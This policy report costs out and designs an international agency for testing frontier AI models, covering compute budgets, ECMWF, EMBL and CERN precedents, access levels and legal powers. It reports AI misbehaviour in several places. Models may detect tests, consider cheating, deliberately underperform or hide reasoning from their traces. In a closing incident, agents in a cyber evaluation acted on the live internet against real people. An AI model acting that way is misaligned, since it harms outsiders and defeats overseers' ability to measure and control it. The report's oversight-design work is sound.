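On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. If the trend continued, reaching 55 per cent would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. At $1.50 per million tokens, one attempt at each of these limits would cost $3, $75 and about $1,900.

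Other subjects benefit less. McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks (published sets of test tasks). They made ten attempts at each task and compared scores at the usual token limit with scores at a higher one.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
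| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software were small partly because the usual token limits were already high. McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. They counted a curve as nearly flat if the last doubling of tokens implied a gain of less than one point for a tenfold increase. On AISI's cyber tasks, none of the ten models they examined had a nearly flat curve at 50 million tokens, so even the larger budget gives only a lower limit on what models can do in hacking.

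Results also depend on the feedback a model gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying raised scores by 9.3 points when models got no feedback on whether an answer was right, and by 25.2 points when they did. A hacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone designing a biological weapon may have to wait weeks for an experiment's results. The agency should give the model the feedback a real attacker would get.

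Spending more on a test does not always raise the score. Hugging Face cites a web-browsing test in which one agent scored 40 per cent for $1,577 and another scored 42 per cent for $171. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, finds that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and eventually none. The agency could therefore raise the token limit in steps and stop once the score stops rising, to avoid using millions of tokens on a test like HealthBench.

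Using fewer tasks is a riskier way to save compute. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 on tests made up of simple questions and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, from keeping only the tasks that earlier models solved 30 to 70 per cent of the time. But this removes the tasks that no model has solved yet, which are the ones an agency looking for new dangers needs most.

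### The price of one deep probe

Benchmarks contain problems that someone has already solved, so testers who want to find out whether a model can discover something new have to give it an open problem and plenty of time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such searches by Mythos Preview. In the first, which took 60 hours, the model found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. In the second, it improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Each search cost about $100,000.

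In the AES search, the model's first answer was that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for new ideas, and it eventually generated a billion tokens. A tester who accepted the first answer would have used very little compute and reached the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, then spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the AES result and writing it up. Three hundred hours is 7.5 working weeks, almost the whole eight-week allowance for testing one model in one risk area. The HAWK attack was easier to check because a computer could run it from start to finish. The agency should choose problems whose results can be checked this way where it can, and expect to pay for searches that find nothing. If one in four searches succeeded, each discovery would cost $400,000.

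### Low, middle and high budgets

The agency's estimated workload is 30 models a year in five risk areas, or 150 evaluations. The budgets below use $1.50 per million tokens, $100,000 per deep probe and $5 per chip-hour. They also add 20 per cent to the cost of tests to cover the AI models that mark the answers. Developers might let the agency use their models free of charge, but someone would still have to provide the chips.

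| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests, 200 tasks each | 5 attempts, 2.5 million tokens: $0.6m | 20 attempts, 2.5 million tokens: $2.3m | 20 attempts, 50 million tokens: $45m |
| Longer tests | None | 40 hardest tasks, 20 attempts, 50 million tokens: $9m | 10 extra tasks in two risk areas, 3 attempts, 10 billion tokens: $27m |
| Deep probes | None | One per model: $3m | One per model in each risk area: $15m |
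| Chips for hosting and research | 8: $0.4m | 144: $6.3m | 1,008: $44.2m |
| Marking | $0.1m | $2.3m | $14.4m |
| *Total a year* | *$1m* | *$23m* | *$146m* |
| *Chips this would rent all year* | *23* | *520* | *3,300* |

With the low budget, the agency could see what a model does easily. It would miss most cyber tasks that take a person a full day, and many things a model manages only once in twenty attempts. The agency could host a single trillion-parameter model but could not fully retrain it, so it might not discover abilities that a little further training would bring out.

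With the middle budget, the agency could test day-long tasks in all five risk areas. It could also retrain trillion-parameter models one at a time, with 60 chips left for hosting other models. It could not test projects that take a person weeks, and it could probe each new model deeply in only one area. This budget is about a quarter of AISI's yearly funding and is probably the least that a credible testing agency needs.

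The high budget allows 10 billion tokens for each of the longest attempts, the same limit Epoch AI sets in MirrorCode. The agency would still not test projects lasting weeks in three risk areas. It also could not repeat a developer's training to see whether another method would have produced a safer model, because $146 million is about a sixth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. But the sum is small by the industry's standards. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends $146 million every 32 hours.

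The price per token is the least certain part of these totals. If the agency's tests could not use the cache, the middle budget would rise from $23 million to about $87 million. The budgets would also go out of date quickly. If the hardest tasks needed 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year and prices halved, testing them would cost 1.7 to 3 times as much after a year. Member states could therefore agree on the length of task the agency must be able to test, and recalculate the compute budget every year.

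## Owning, sharing or renting compute: lessons from ECMWF, EMBL and CERN

On the middle budget, an AI agency would need 144 chips to host and study models, and would do most of its other computing by querying developers' models. European governments already share much larger machines. ECMWF has issued global weather forecasts since 1979, using computers its member states fund jointly. It also faced a problem similar to the AI agency's when researchers at Google, Huawei and Nvidia built AI models that beat its forecasts on many measures.

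### How ECMWF gets its money and its buildings

ECMWF's 23 member states and 12 co-operating states contributed £62.7 million in 2024, a third of its revenue, according to its *Financial Statements of Account 2024*. Outside projects, largely for the European Union, brought in £82.3 million, and sales of forecasts and data another £12.6 million. Its computers cost £23.6 million, or about $32 million. That is 40 per cent more than the AI agency's middle compute budget, so it is not unusual for governments to share a bill of this size.

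ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 578 staff: 305 in Reading in England, 222 in Bonn and 51 in Bologna, where the supercomputer is. New staff typically get renewable contracts of up to four years.

ECMWF's supercomputer used to be in Reading, but the site became too cramped. Its council invited states to offer a home for a bigger data centre, received their replies in 2016 and chose Bologna (ECMWF, 2024). The region of Emilia-Romagna owns the building and lends it to ECMWF free of charge for an initial 25 years (ECMWF, 2021). The Italian authorities formally handed it over in 2022.

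The Bologna site can draw 10 megawatts. If an advanced AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 144 chips need about 0.3 megawatts. Even the 3,300 chips that the agency could rent on the high budget would need less than 7 megawatts. The agency could therefore use an ordinary data centre rather than one as large as an AI developer's.

A host that provides a free building also gains some power over the organisation using it. Emilia-Romagna has no reason to undermine ECMWF's weather forecasts, but a country that hosted the AI agency might want to protect its own AI companies.

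### Buying a supercomputer every four or five years

ECMWF upgrades its supercomputer every four or five years on average, according to ECMWF's *Supercomputer facility*. IBM supplied the machines from 2002 to 2014 and Cray from 2014 to 2022, and the French company Atos has supplied them since. The table gives the dates for the current machine and its planned successor.

| Step | Current machine | Next machine |
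|---|---|---|
| Call for bids | November 2018 | October 2025 |
| Bids due | March 2019 | February 2026 |
| Contract | December 2019 | December 2026 (planned) |
| Forecasts begin | October 2022 (planned for September 2021) | After installation in phases during 2027 |
| Contract ends | October 2027 | October 2032 |

ECMWF took 13 months to choose Atos and another 34 to start forecasting on the new machine. The late handover of the building may explain part of the delay. ECMWF has a useful precaution for its next purchase. According to its *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility* (2025), it can extend the current contract by a month or a quarter at a time if the replacement is late.

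ECMWF pays for its supercomputer as a service instead of buying it. The Atos contract is worth over €80 million, but ECMWF's accounts value all its property and equipment at £16.6 million. ECMWF judged bidders on the performance they committed to deliver, as well as on risk, support, environmental impact and price. An AI agency could likewise require bidders to run the agency's own evaluations instead of relying on the advertised speed of their chips.

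ECMWF's current machine was about five times as powerful as its predecessor. That was a large improvement for weather forecasting, but the number of tokens needed for the hardest AI tests may grow that much in about a year, so an international AI agency could not wait four years for each upgrade. ECMWF has also needed faster upgrades for its own AI work. Its main machine came with 128 Nvidia A100 chips, and by 2024 its council had approved money for more AI hardware partway through the contract.

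ECMWF gives a quarter of its supercomputer's time to urgent forecasting, a quarter to member states and the rest to its own researchers. It spreads the urgent work over two of its four clusters and fills the gaps with research, so little capacity sits idle. An AI agency's testing would also come in bursts, so it could fill the gaps between tests in the same way.

### How ECMWF answered the technology companies

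ECMWF's traditional model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and water move. Models from Nvidia, Huawei and Google learn from past weather instead, and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip. Nvidia's researchers published their model in February 2022, Huawei's published theirs in November, and Google's published GraphCast in December. ECMWF built its own model of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

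| Date | What ECMWF did |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Its council approved £8.365 million for a four-year machine-learning project |
| October 2023 | Began experimental AIFS forecasts on a grid of about 110 km |
| February 2024 | Refined the grid to about 31 km |
| 25 February 2025 | Made AIFS part of its official service |
| 1 July 2025 | Added a set of 51 varied forecasts, which show how uncertain the weather is |

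AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

*AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), a paper with 16 authors, describes training the finer version of the model on 64 A100 chips in about a week. That is about 10,750 chip-hours, which would cost about $27,000 even at the faster H100's price of $2.50 an hour. Grok 4's final training run cost roughly 32,000 times as much. ECMWF must have spent far more on trial runs and salaries, but it already had twice as many chips as it needed for the final run.

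In tests on 2022 weather, AIFS's errors were about 10 per cent smaller than the traditional model's on most measures. In longer forecasts of the general pressure pattern, it gained more than 12 hours, so its seven-day forecast was about as good as the traditional model's six-and-a-half-day forecast. It predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better but underestimated their strength, and it blurred small features. Its scores were close to those of Google's GraphCast, and each model led for weeks at a time. Google has since published newer models, so these results don't show which developer leads today.

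The earlier AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) fixed this in the next version, described in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, by adding a last step during training that replaces any negative amount with zero. This also improved the rain forecasts in general. The paper has 21 authors, ten of whom had worked on the first paper. They trained the model in about three days on Leonardo, a European supercomputer next door to ECMWF in Bologna.

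AIFS's medium-range errors are now 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the traditional model's, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026). ECMWF still runs both. The traditional model uses a finer grid, 9 km for its set of forecasts, and turns each day's observations into the starting point AIFS needs.

### Why ECMWF could keep pace

The companies building weather models trained them on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and relied on starting conditions such as ECMWF's to make real forecasts. ECMWF could train on the same data without asking anyone's permission, and its scientists knew the data's faults.

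The companies also published how their models worked. Lang and colleagues based the first AIFS partly on GraphCast and took much of their training method from it. Catching up with a published idea was much easier for ECMWF than having the idea first. ECMWF also ran GraphCast every day alongside its own model, so it could see how far behind it was.

ECMWF could draw on money and staff it already had for its machine-learning project. The project costs about £2.1 million a year, 3 per cent of the states' contributions, and the council paid for it from the previous year's surplus, so ECMWF did not have to wait for a new round of contributions. It already employed experts who could judge forecasts, and some had been experimenting with machine learning since 2018. Seventeen national weather services also took part (ECMWF, 2026).

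An AI agency that hired well would have experts, like ECMWF. But it would own none of the developers' training data, and developers no longer publish much about how they train their best models. If ECMWF had needed $870 million for one training run, its data and experts would not have been enough.

### EMBL and the AlphaFold database

EMBL limits most of its staff to nine years, after which they take their skills back to universities and national institutes. This is longer than the IAEA's five to seven years. On the earlier assumptions about training and hiring, a post whose holders stay nine years has a trained person in it 87 per cent of the time. The limit suits research groups better than it suits the European Bioinformatics Institute, EMBL's data institute near Cambridge, which has to keep public databases running for decades.

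When AI changed its field, EMBL chose to work with DeepMind, the company responsible. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier method. It was trained on about 170,000 structures that scientists had deposited over half a century in a public archive that EMBL's data institute helps to run. In July 2021 DeepMind and EMBL opened a free database of more than 350,000 predicted structures, and a year later it held over 200 million. DeepMind did the computing, while EMBL hosts the results and links them to its other databases.

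Scientists got AlphaFold's predictions sooner than they would have if EMBL had tried to build a rival model. But EMBL's role in the AlphaFold database gave it no control over the next model. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code, offered a website with a daily limit on use, and released the code six months later, after many scientists had complained. An AI agency that relied on a friendly developer would have similarly little control over later models, and it might also have to publish bad news about that developer.

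### CERN's computing grid

CERN's particle accelerator produces far more data than CERN's own computers can process, so about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries share the work. CERN records the raw data, does the initial processing and supplies only around a fifth of the computing. About a dozen large centres keep second copies and reprocess the data, and the smaller ones mostly run simulations and analyses. Each year the teams running the experiments estimate what they will need, outside experts check the estimates, and the funding bodies pledge resources under an agreement that isn't legally binding.

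The grid works because each particle collision is a separate problem, so a computer in Taiwan can process one without waiting for a computer in Italy. Many AI evaluations can be divided just as easily. The 4,000 attempts in the evaluation priced earlier, for example, do not depend on one another. Several national institutes could each run a share of them on an open-weight model, and the agency could send some tasks to two institutes to check whether their results match.

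Retraining a trillion-parameter model would not work on a grid of centres, because at least 84 chips have to exchange data constantly. The agency would also have to send its secret questions to every centre in the grid, and any centre could leak them.

### Where weather, biology and physics are poor guides

ECMWF spends about as much on computers in a year as Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in seven hours. A public body with good data and a few dozen experts could match the companies in weather forecasting because the models were small. No plausible budget would let the AI agency match them in building frontier models, but it can still afford to test those models.

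ECMWF, EMBL and CERN also benefit from sharing data. ECMWF opened its full catalogue of real-time data to everyone in October 2025, and other scientists find mistakes in such data at no cost to ECMWF. The AI agency would have much more to keep secret, so it would need tighter control of its machines than these organisations do and would get less help finding its mistakes.

ECMWF can check a forecast against the next day's weather. An AI agency's test results would be harder to trust, because a developer may want its model to pass and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Companies used ECMWF's data and had no reason to keep it out of weather forecasting. Some of the companies that an AI agency would inspect also design chips or rent them out, so the agency could end up relying on them for computing power.

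### The agency's four options

| | Cost | Delay | Secrecy | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own machine, or one supplied under a service contract | Lowest if busy | One to four years | Best | Host country; supplier, by refusing repairs |
| Share of a member's supercomputer | Low, sometimes free | Months, once the machine exists | Depends on the operator and its government | Host government |
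| Commercial cloud | High for steady use | Days for a few chips, longer for hundreds | Provider controls the hardware | Provider, or its government |
| Credits from developers | Free | Days | None from that developer | Developer |

Whether owning is cheaper depends on how many chips the agency needs and how heavily it uses them. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips, which is about $56,000 per chip. Suppose the agency pays $60,000 per chip, uses each for four years and pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Suppose it also hires two, five or ten engineers to run the hardware, at the $350,000 per post assumed earlier, and a member state lends the building.

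| Chips | Owning, per year | Renting all year at $5 an hour | Owning is cheaper if the chips are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $0.8m | $0.35m | Never |
| 144 | $4.3m | $6.3m | More than 68% of the time |
| 1,008 | $21.3m | $44.2m | More than 48% of the time |

With eight chips, the engineers cost more than the hardware. With 144, owning saves $2 million a year if researchers use the chips between tests, but the agency is then tied to chips that may be out of date halfway through their service life. Reliable access may matter more than the saving. Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* that a service with fixed deadlines needs guaranteed access to its own machines. An AI agency with four weeks to test a model before release would be in the same position.

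The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets much of its compute by sharing. It has priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion through two national programmes: the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, and the exascale programme, for still larger computers. AISI does not appear to publish how much of these machines it uses. For scale, 144 chips would be less than 3 per cent of Isambard-AI.

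An international agency could buy a share in a machine that several countries own. The European Union's supercomputing body has awarded a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI in northern Finland (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). Six countries share the cost with the EU body, and the machine is due in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026) reports that the Czech Republic is contributing €7.37 million. That is about $8.5 million, enough to buy roughly 150 chips at Isambard-AI's price, excluding running costs.

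However, the host government can change its mind about providing compute. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of planned public computing, including £800 million for an exascale machine in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh project the following June. AISI had to accept the decision because it is part of the same government. An international agency would have even less say, and might lose its place in the queue when it was testing one of the host's own companies.

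Renting from a commercial cloud is the quickest way to get chips, and it suits busy weeks because the agency can stop paying afterwards. The three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have all invested in companies that build frontier models, and Google also builds its own. The agency could encrypt its files, and some newer chips also protect data during processing, but the provider would still know when a large test was running.

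American providers also have to obey American sanctions. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, and he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. Whatever happened in that case, an international inspector should not keep its only copy of any file with a provider that a member state can order to cut off service.

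The agency has to query closed models on developers' chips in any case, and credits from those developers could cover up to $14 million of the $23 million middle budget. At that level, more than 60 per cent of the agency's compute would be a gift from companies it tests, and each company could withdraw its gift after an unfavourable report. The agency should instead pay for queries, or get them under a law or treaty that obliges developers to provide them. Either way, the developer can see the agency's questions unless the agency also controls the machine that runs the model.

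### Export licences

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, so the agency's host country could determine what it can buy. A rule published in January 2025 would have given almost unrestricted access to 18 close allies, including Italy and the United Kingdom but not Austria or Switzerland, which host many UN agencies. A buyer in either of those two countries could have ordered about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, or fewer than half as many next-generation chips. That limit would have allowed an order of 144 chips, but not 1,008 of the newer ones. The US government withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

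A licence can also restrict who uses the chips, which would be awkward for an agency with Chinese staff. Sharing a machine or renting cloud computing avoids the purchase, but restrictions on users may still apply. The founding states could ask the United States for a standing exemption for the agency. If the United States did not join, the agency would do better to put its machines in a country with easy access to chips, even if its headquarters were elsewhere.

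### A mixture

ECMWF produces its forecasts at its own site, trains AI models on a shared European machine and runs a cloud for its members. For its next purchase, ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)* lets suppliers put the part for training AI in Bologna, a remote data centre or a public cloud, but requires the forecasting computers to be in Bologna.

An AI agency could divide its work in a similar way. Secret test questions, unreleased models and anything to do with weapons would stay on two racks of its own, with 72 chips each, under a service contract that lets it replace the chips after two years. Research on open-weight models could go to a member's supercomputer, preferably in a different country from the racks. Published tests could go to whichever cloud was cheapest that month. The agency should open the tender for its racks as soon as it has a budget,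 and rent chips until they arrive, because ECMWF's last purchase took almost four years.

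## Getting access to models and keeping them secure

Even with enough chips, the agency cannot test a closed model unless the developer cooperates. Developers have reason to hesitate, because the people who can examine a model most closely are also well placed to leak it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes how developers restrict access because they worry about security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to test properly.

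### What each level of access can establish

Hurel and colleagues sort access by depth. They place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It gives testers some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, and sometimes the chance to train the model further on the developer's system. The paper also counts the training data and the developer's own documents as part of white-box access. Which version of the model the developer provides, and when, matters just as much as depth, because a tester can examine the wrong version thoroughly.

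A tester using the public interface can prove that a model will do something dangerous, but not that it never will. If 3,000 requests produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 0.1 per cent, because at that rate a tester would see no dangerous answers about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model that handled ten million similar requests a day would then give 10,000 dangerous answers. Unlike deeper access, public access lets the agency open accounts under other names and check that the model on sale behaves like the one it tested. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, so the agency would need legal protection to do this.

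If the agency tests a model before release, a bad result can still delay the release or change the safeguards. A British minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But testers usually get a copy saved partway through development, and if the developer keeps training the model afterwards, the test report describes a version nobody will use. The developer could give the agency a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if any parameter changes. An inspector could then check that the model running in the data centre has the same fingerprint as the one the agency tested.

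Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes its abilities hard to measure. A model that completes 3 per cent of a set of weapons tasks may be nearly incapable of them, or it may be able to do 60 per cent of them but refuse 95 per cent of the time. The agency therefore needs a version without safety training, to measure what a criminal could do with a stolen copy or after defeating the safeguards, and the ordinary version, to measure how well the safeguards hold.

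Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They can show that the model recognised a test, considered cheating or misunderstood the question, none of which is obvious from its score. Developers often show customers only a summary, partly because a rival could use the full text to train its own model. Traces are useful evidence of what went wrong, but a trace that shows no problem proves little, because the text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

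With white-box access, testers can look for signs of concealment inside the model and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. In AISI's exercise with deliberately underperforming models, a little further training worked better than questioning. Testers do not always need a copy of the parameters to retrain a model, because the developer can run the training on its own chips with the agency's data. The agency would then have to trust the developer to run the training exactly as asked.

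Training records help explain a good test result. They can show whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, as it may claim in its safety case, or whether the data included the agency's test questions. Nobody can read trillions of words, so the agency would search the data by computer on the developer's premises. It would also want to know whether the developer had penalised the model for suspicious reasoning traces, since that can teach a model to leave such reasoning out of its traces.

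Companies use some models internally for months before selling them, and never sell others. This matters more now that developers use AI to build their next models, a practice that de Zoete and Burnikell told the British Prime Minister is speeding up development. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning traces. METR asked whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside a company. Tests of the model are most informative about means. Opportunity depends on what the company lets its agents do and how closely it watches them, so evaluators also need to see the agents' permissions and logs and talk to staff. The agency's right of access should therefore begin when a company first deploys a model internally, not when it plans a release.

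### The minimum conditions in AEF-1

AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, is a standard for independent evaluations of AI. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a study of who tests AI and how, the EU AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions:

- technical access, which means at least open-ended queries and ideally the model's internals;
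- enough compute to explore and to repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

This minimum is low for an international agency. A tester using only the public interface could meet the technical condition but could not learn most of what deeper levels of access would show.

The agency would also have to define "enough" in numbers. The largest evaluation priced earlier makes 4,000 attempts of 5.6 hours each. To finish it in a week, the agency would have to run 133 attempts at once and process about 20 million tokens a minute. With four weeks, it would need to run only 33 at once. If an agreement gave the agency four weeks but kept an ordinary customer's usage limit, the test might still be impossible.

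Freedom to present the results may be the hardest condition to secure. METR gave each company a private report, and each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published. At a parliamentary hearing in November, the MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions protect real secrets, but readers cannot tell which. The agency could hear the developer's objections, make the final decision on what to publish and state whether anything it left out had affected the conclusion.

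### What obliges developers to cooperate

AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 without any legal right to see them. It still depends on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned in November 2026 that it can no longer take this for granted. In September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, the White House made the request that interrupted AISI's access for 17 days. An international agency with voluntary agreements could also lose access to a model because of one company's decision or a request from that company's government.

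AISI's letter to the Prime Minister, dated 29 November, made the case for oversight more urgent. De Zoete and Burnikell believe, though they are highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, responded with four principles, including independent verification, possibly by experts working inside AI companies. He wants a G20 agreement in 2027, but such principles aren't binding until a legislature turns them into law.

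Testing in the United States is also voluntary, although Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets the developer decide whether to have one.

The European Union has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and further technical means, including source code. The Commission's draft enforcement rules were more specific, covering the parameters, the computers that host the model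 and every level of access the developer's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict AI rules. The institute welcomed the detail because vague wording could lead to long court cases.

But the EU's powers are weakest over unreleased models, which the agency most needs to see. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could dispute a demand for access to an unreleased model. A model that stays inside the company may never reach the market. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised outside evaluators sufficient access, including to versions without safeguards where appropriate. But Hurel and colleagues point out that the code does not define what is appropriate.

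Laws elsewhere offer less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions. Ninety rely on developers to assess themselves, and only thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party.

### Evaluators inside companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law that would place evaluators inside frontier developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would do the same with government evaluators, according to Transformer. Resident evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use without the developer having to send the model's parameters anywhere.

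*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators get the same access as the developer's senior staff who do similar work. This is easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" access, because an evaluator can ask what those staff are able to see. The company may still dispute whether a particular request is necessary. The paper also recommends keeping logs and watching for unusual activity, which would show if an evaluator had gone beyond the agreed review.

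The developer could misuse the same logs to learn what the evaluators suspect. The paper warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. The agency could protect that independence by paying the evaluators itself, moving them between developers as with its other testers, and keeping their notes on its own computers.

Placing two resident evaluators at each of eight developers would take 16 of the agency's 29 evaluators. The agency could probably spare residents only for the few developers with the most capable internal models, and would send visiting teams to the rest.

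### Reaching American and Chinese developers

None of these arrangements yet gives an international body its own right to enter a developer. The table shows how far each could go.

| Legal basis | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement with the agency | While the company and Washington are willing | While the company and Beijing are willing |
| EU AI Act, with the agency as the Commission's appointed expert | For models on the EU market | For models on the EU market |
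| US law on resident evaluators | If Congress lets foreign inspectors take part | No |
| Treaty that both countries put into national law | Yes | Yes |

Having the European Commission appoint the agency is probably the quickest way to give it some legal force. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a body to vet the Commission's outside evaluators and audit their methods, which the agency could also do. But the agency would then be working for the EU. Confidentiality rules might stop it from sharing results with its other members, and a company could escape by leaving the European market.

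A group of member states could go further and allow only models that the agency had tested into their markets. The effect would depend on how much the developer earned in those countries. A Chinese company with few foreign customers would lose little by refusing the tests. If the company published its model's parameters, the agency could test that version without permission, but would learn nothing about the company's training records or internal models.

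Only a treaty would cover everything, and the IAEA's agreements with the United States and China suggest what the two countries might accept. Both have nuclear weapons and neither had to admit inspectors, but each signed a "voluntary offer" agreement, under which it lists the civilian sites that the IAEA may choose to inspect. A similar AI treaty might open commercial models to the agency but exclude military ones, and each government would decide which of its models count as military. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national institutes develop the technical means together. A treaty would be easier to sign if both sides had already tried the methods it relies on.

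### Where to run the tests

The agency could test models at the developer's site, in a sealed facility that it shares with developers, or on its own machines.

| | Developer's site | Sealed shared facility | Agency's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could steal the model | The same people as before, plus visiting testers | Nobody acting alone, if the seals work | Agency staff, or anyone who breaks in |
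| Who could see the test questions | The developer, unless software hides them | Agency staff | Agency staff |
| What the agency could examine | Everything, including training records and logs | The model and its internals | The model and its internals |
| Main weakness | The developer controls the equipment | Nobody has yet built one for this purpose | Several companies' models in one place |

Developers would be most reluctant to let the agency keep their models. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year. If the agency holds copies of all five and is as secure as each developer, the expected number of stolen models doubles from one every ten years to one every five. The chance of losing all five in the same year rises from about three in a billion to 2 per cent, because one break-in would be enough. A foreign intelligence service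 would have more reason to attack the agency than to attack any single company.

The main problem with testing at the developer's site is keeping the test questions secret from the developer. Software may solve part of this. MINT Research describes a 2026 pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. The Google DeepMind researchers involved think guaranteed secrecy will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. The agency would still need its own engineers to confirm that the software worked as described.

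In a sealed facility, the developer would load an encrypted copy of the model and the agency would load its questions. Only scores and approved extracts would leave, and both sides would watch the operators erase the machines afterwards. The idea has a nuclear precedent. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA designed equipment to measure secret weapons material and show inspectors only whether it passed agreed thresholds. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but the three never put it into regular use. An AI version would face a similar difficulty, because both sides would have to trust chips and software that one of them might have tampered with.

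The agency should probably run most tests at developers' sites and reserve the sealed facility for its most secret questions, especially those about weapons. The two racks proposed earlier could serve as that facility if developers helped inspect and lock them. The agency would then keep permanent copies only of open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

### AISI's testing incident

Evaluators must also protect the outside world from the models they test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Some of the AI agents had acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. The agents had gone beyond the test in 10 of 122 attempts at one exercise. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and began an investigation.

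Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to the company's Mythos 5 model. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests, and was using a version without the cyber safeguards included in Anthropic's general releases. Both choices make a test more realistic, but together they leave the testing environment as the main barrier between the model and the public.

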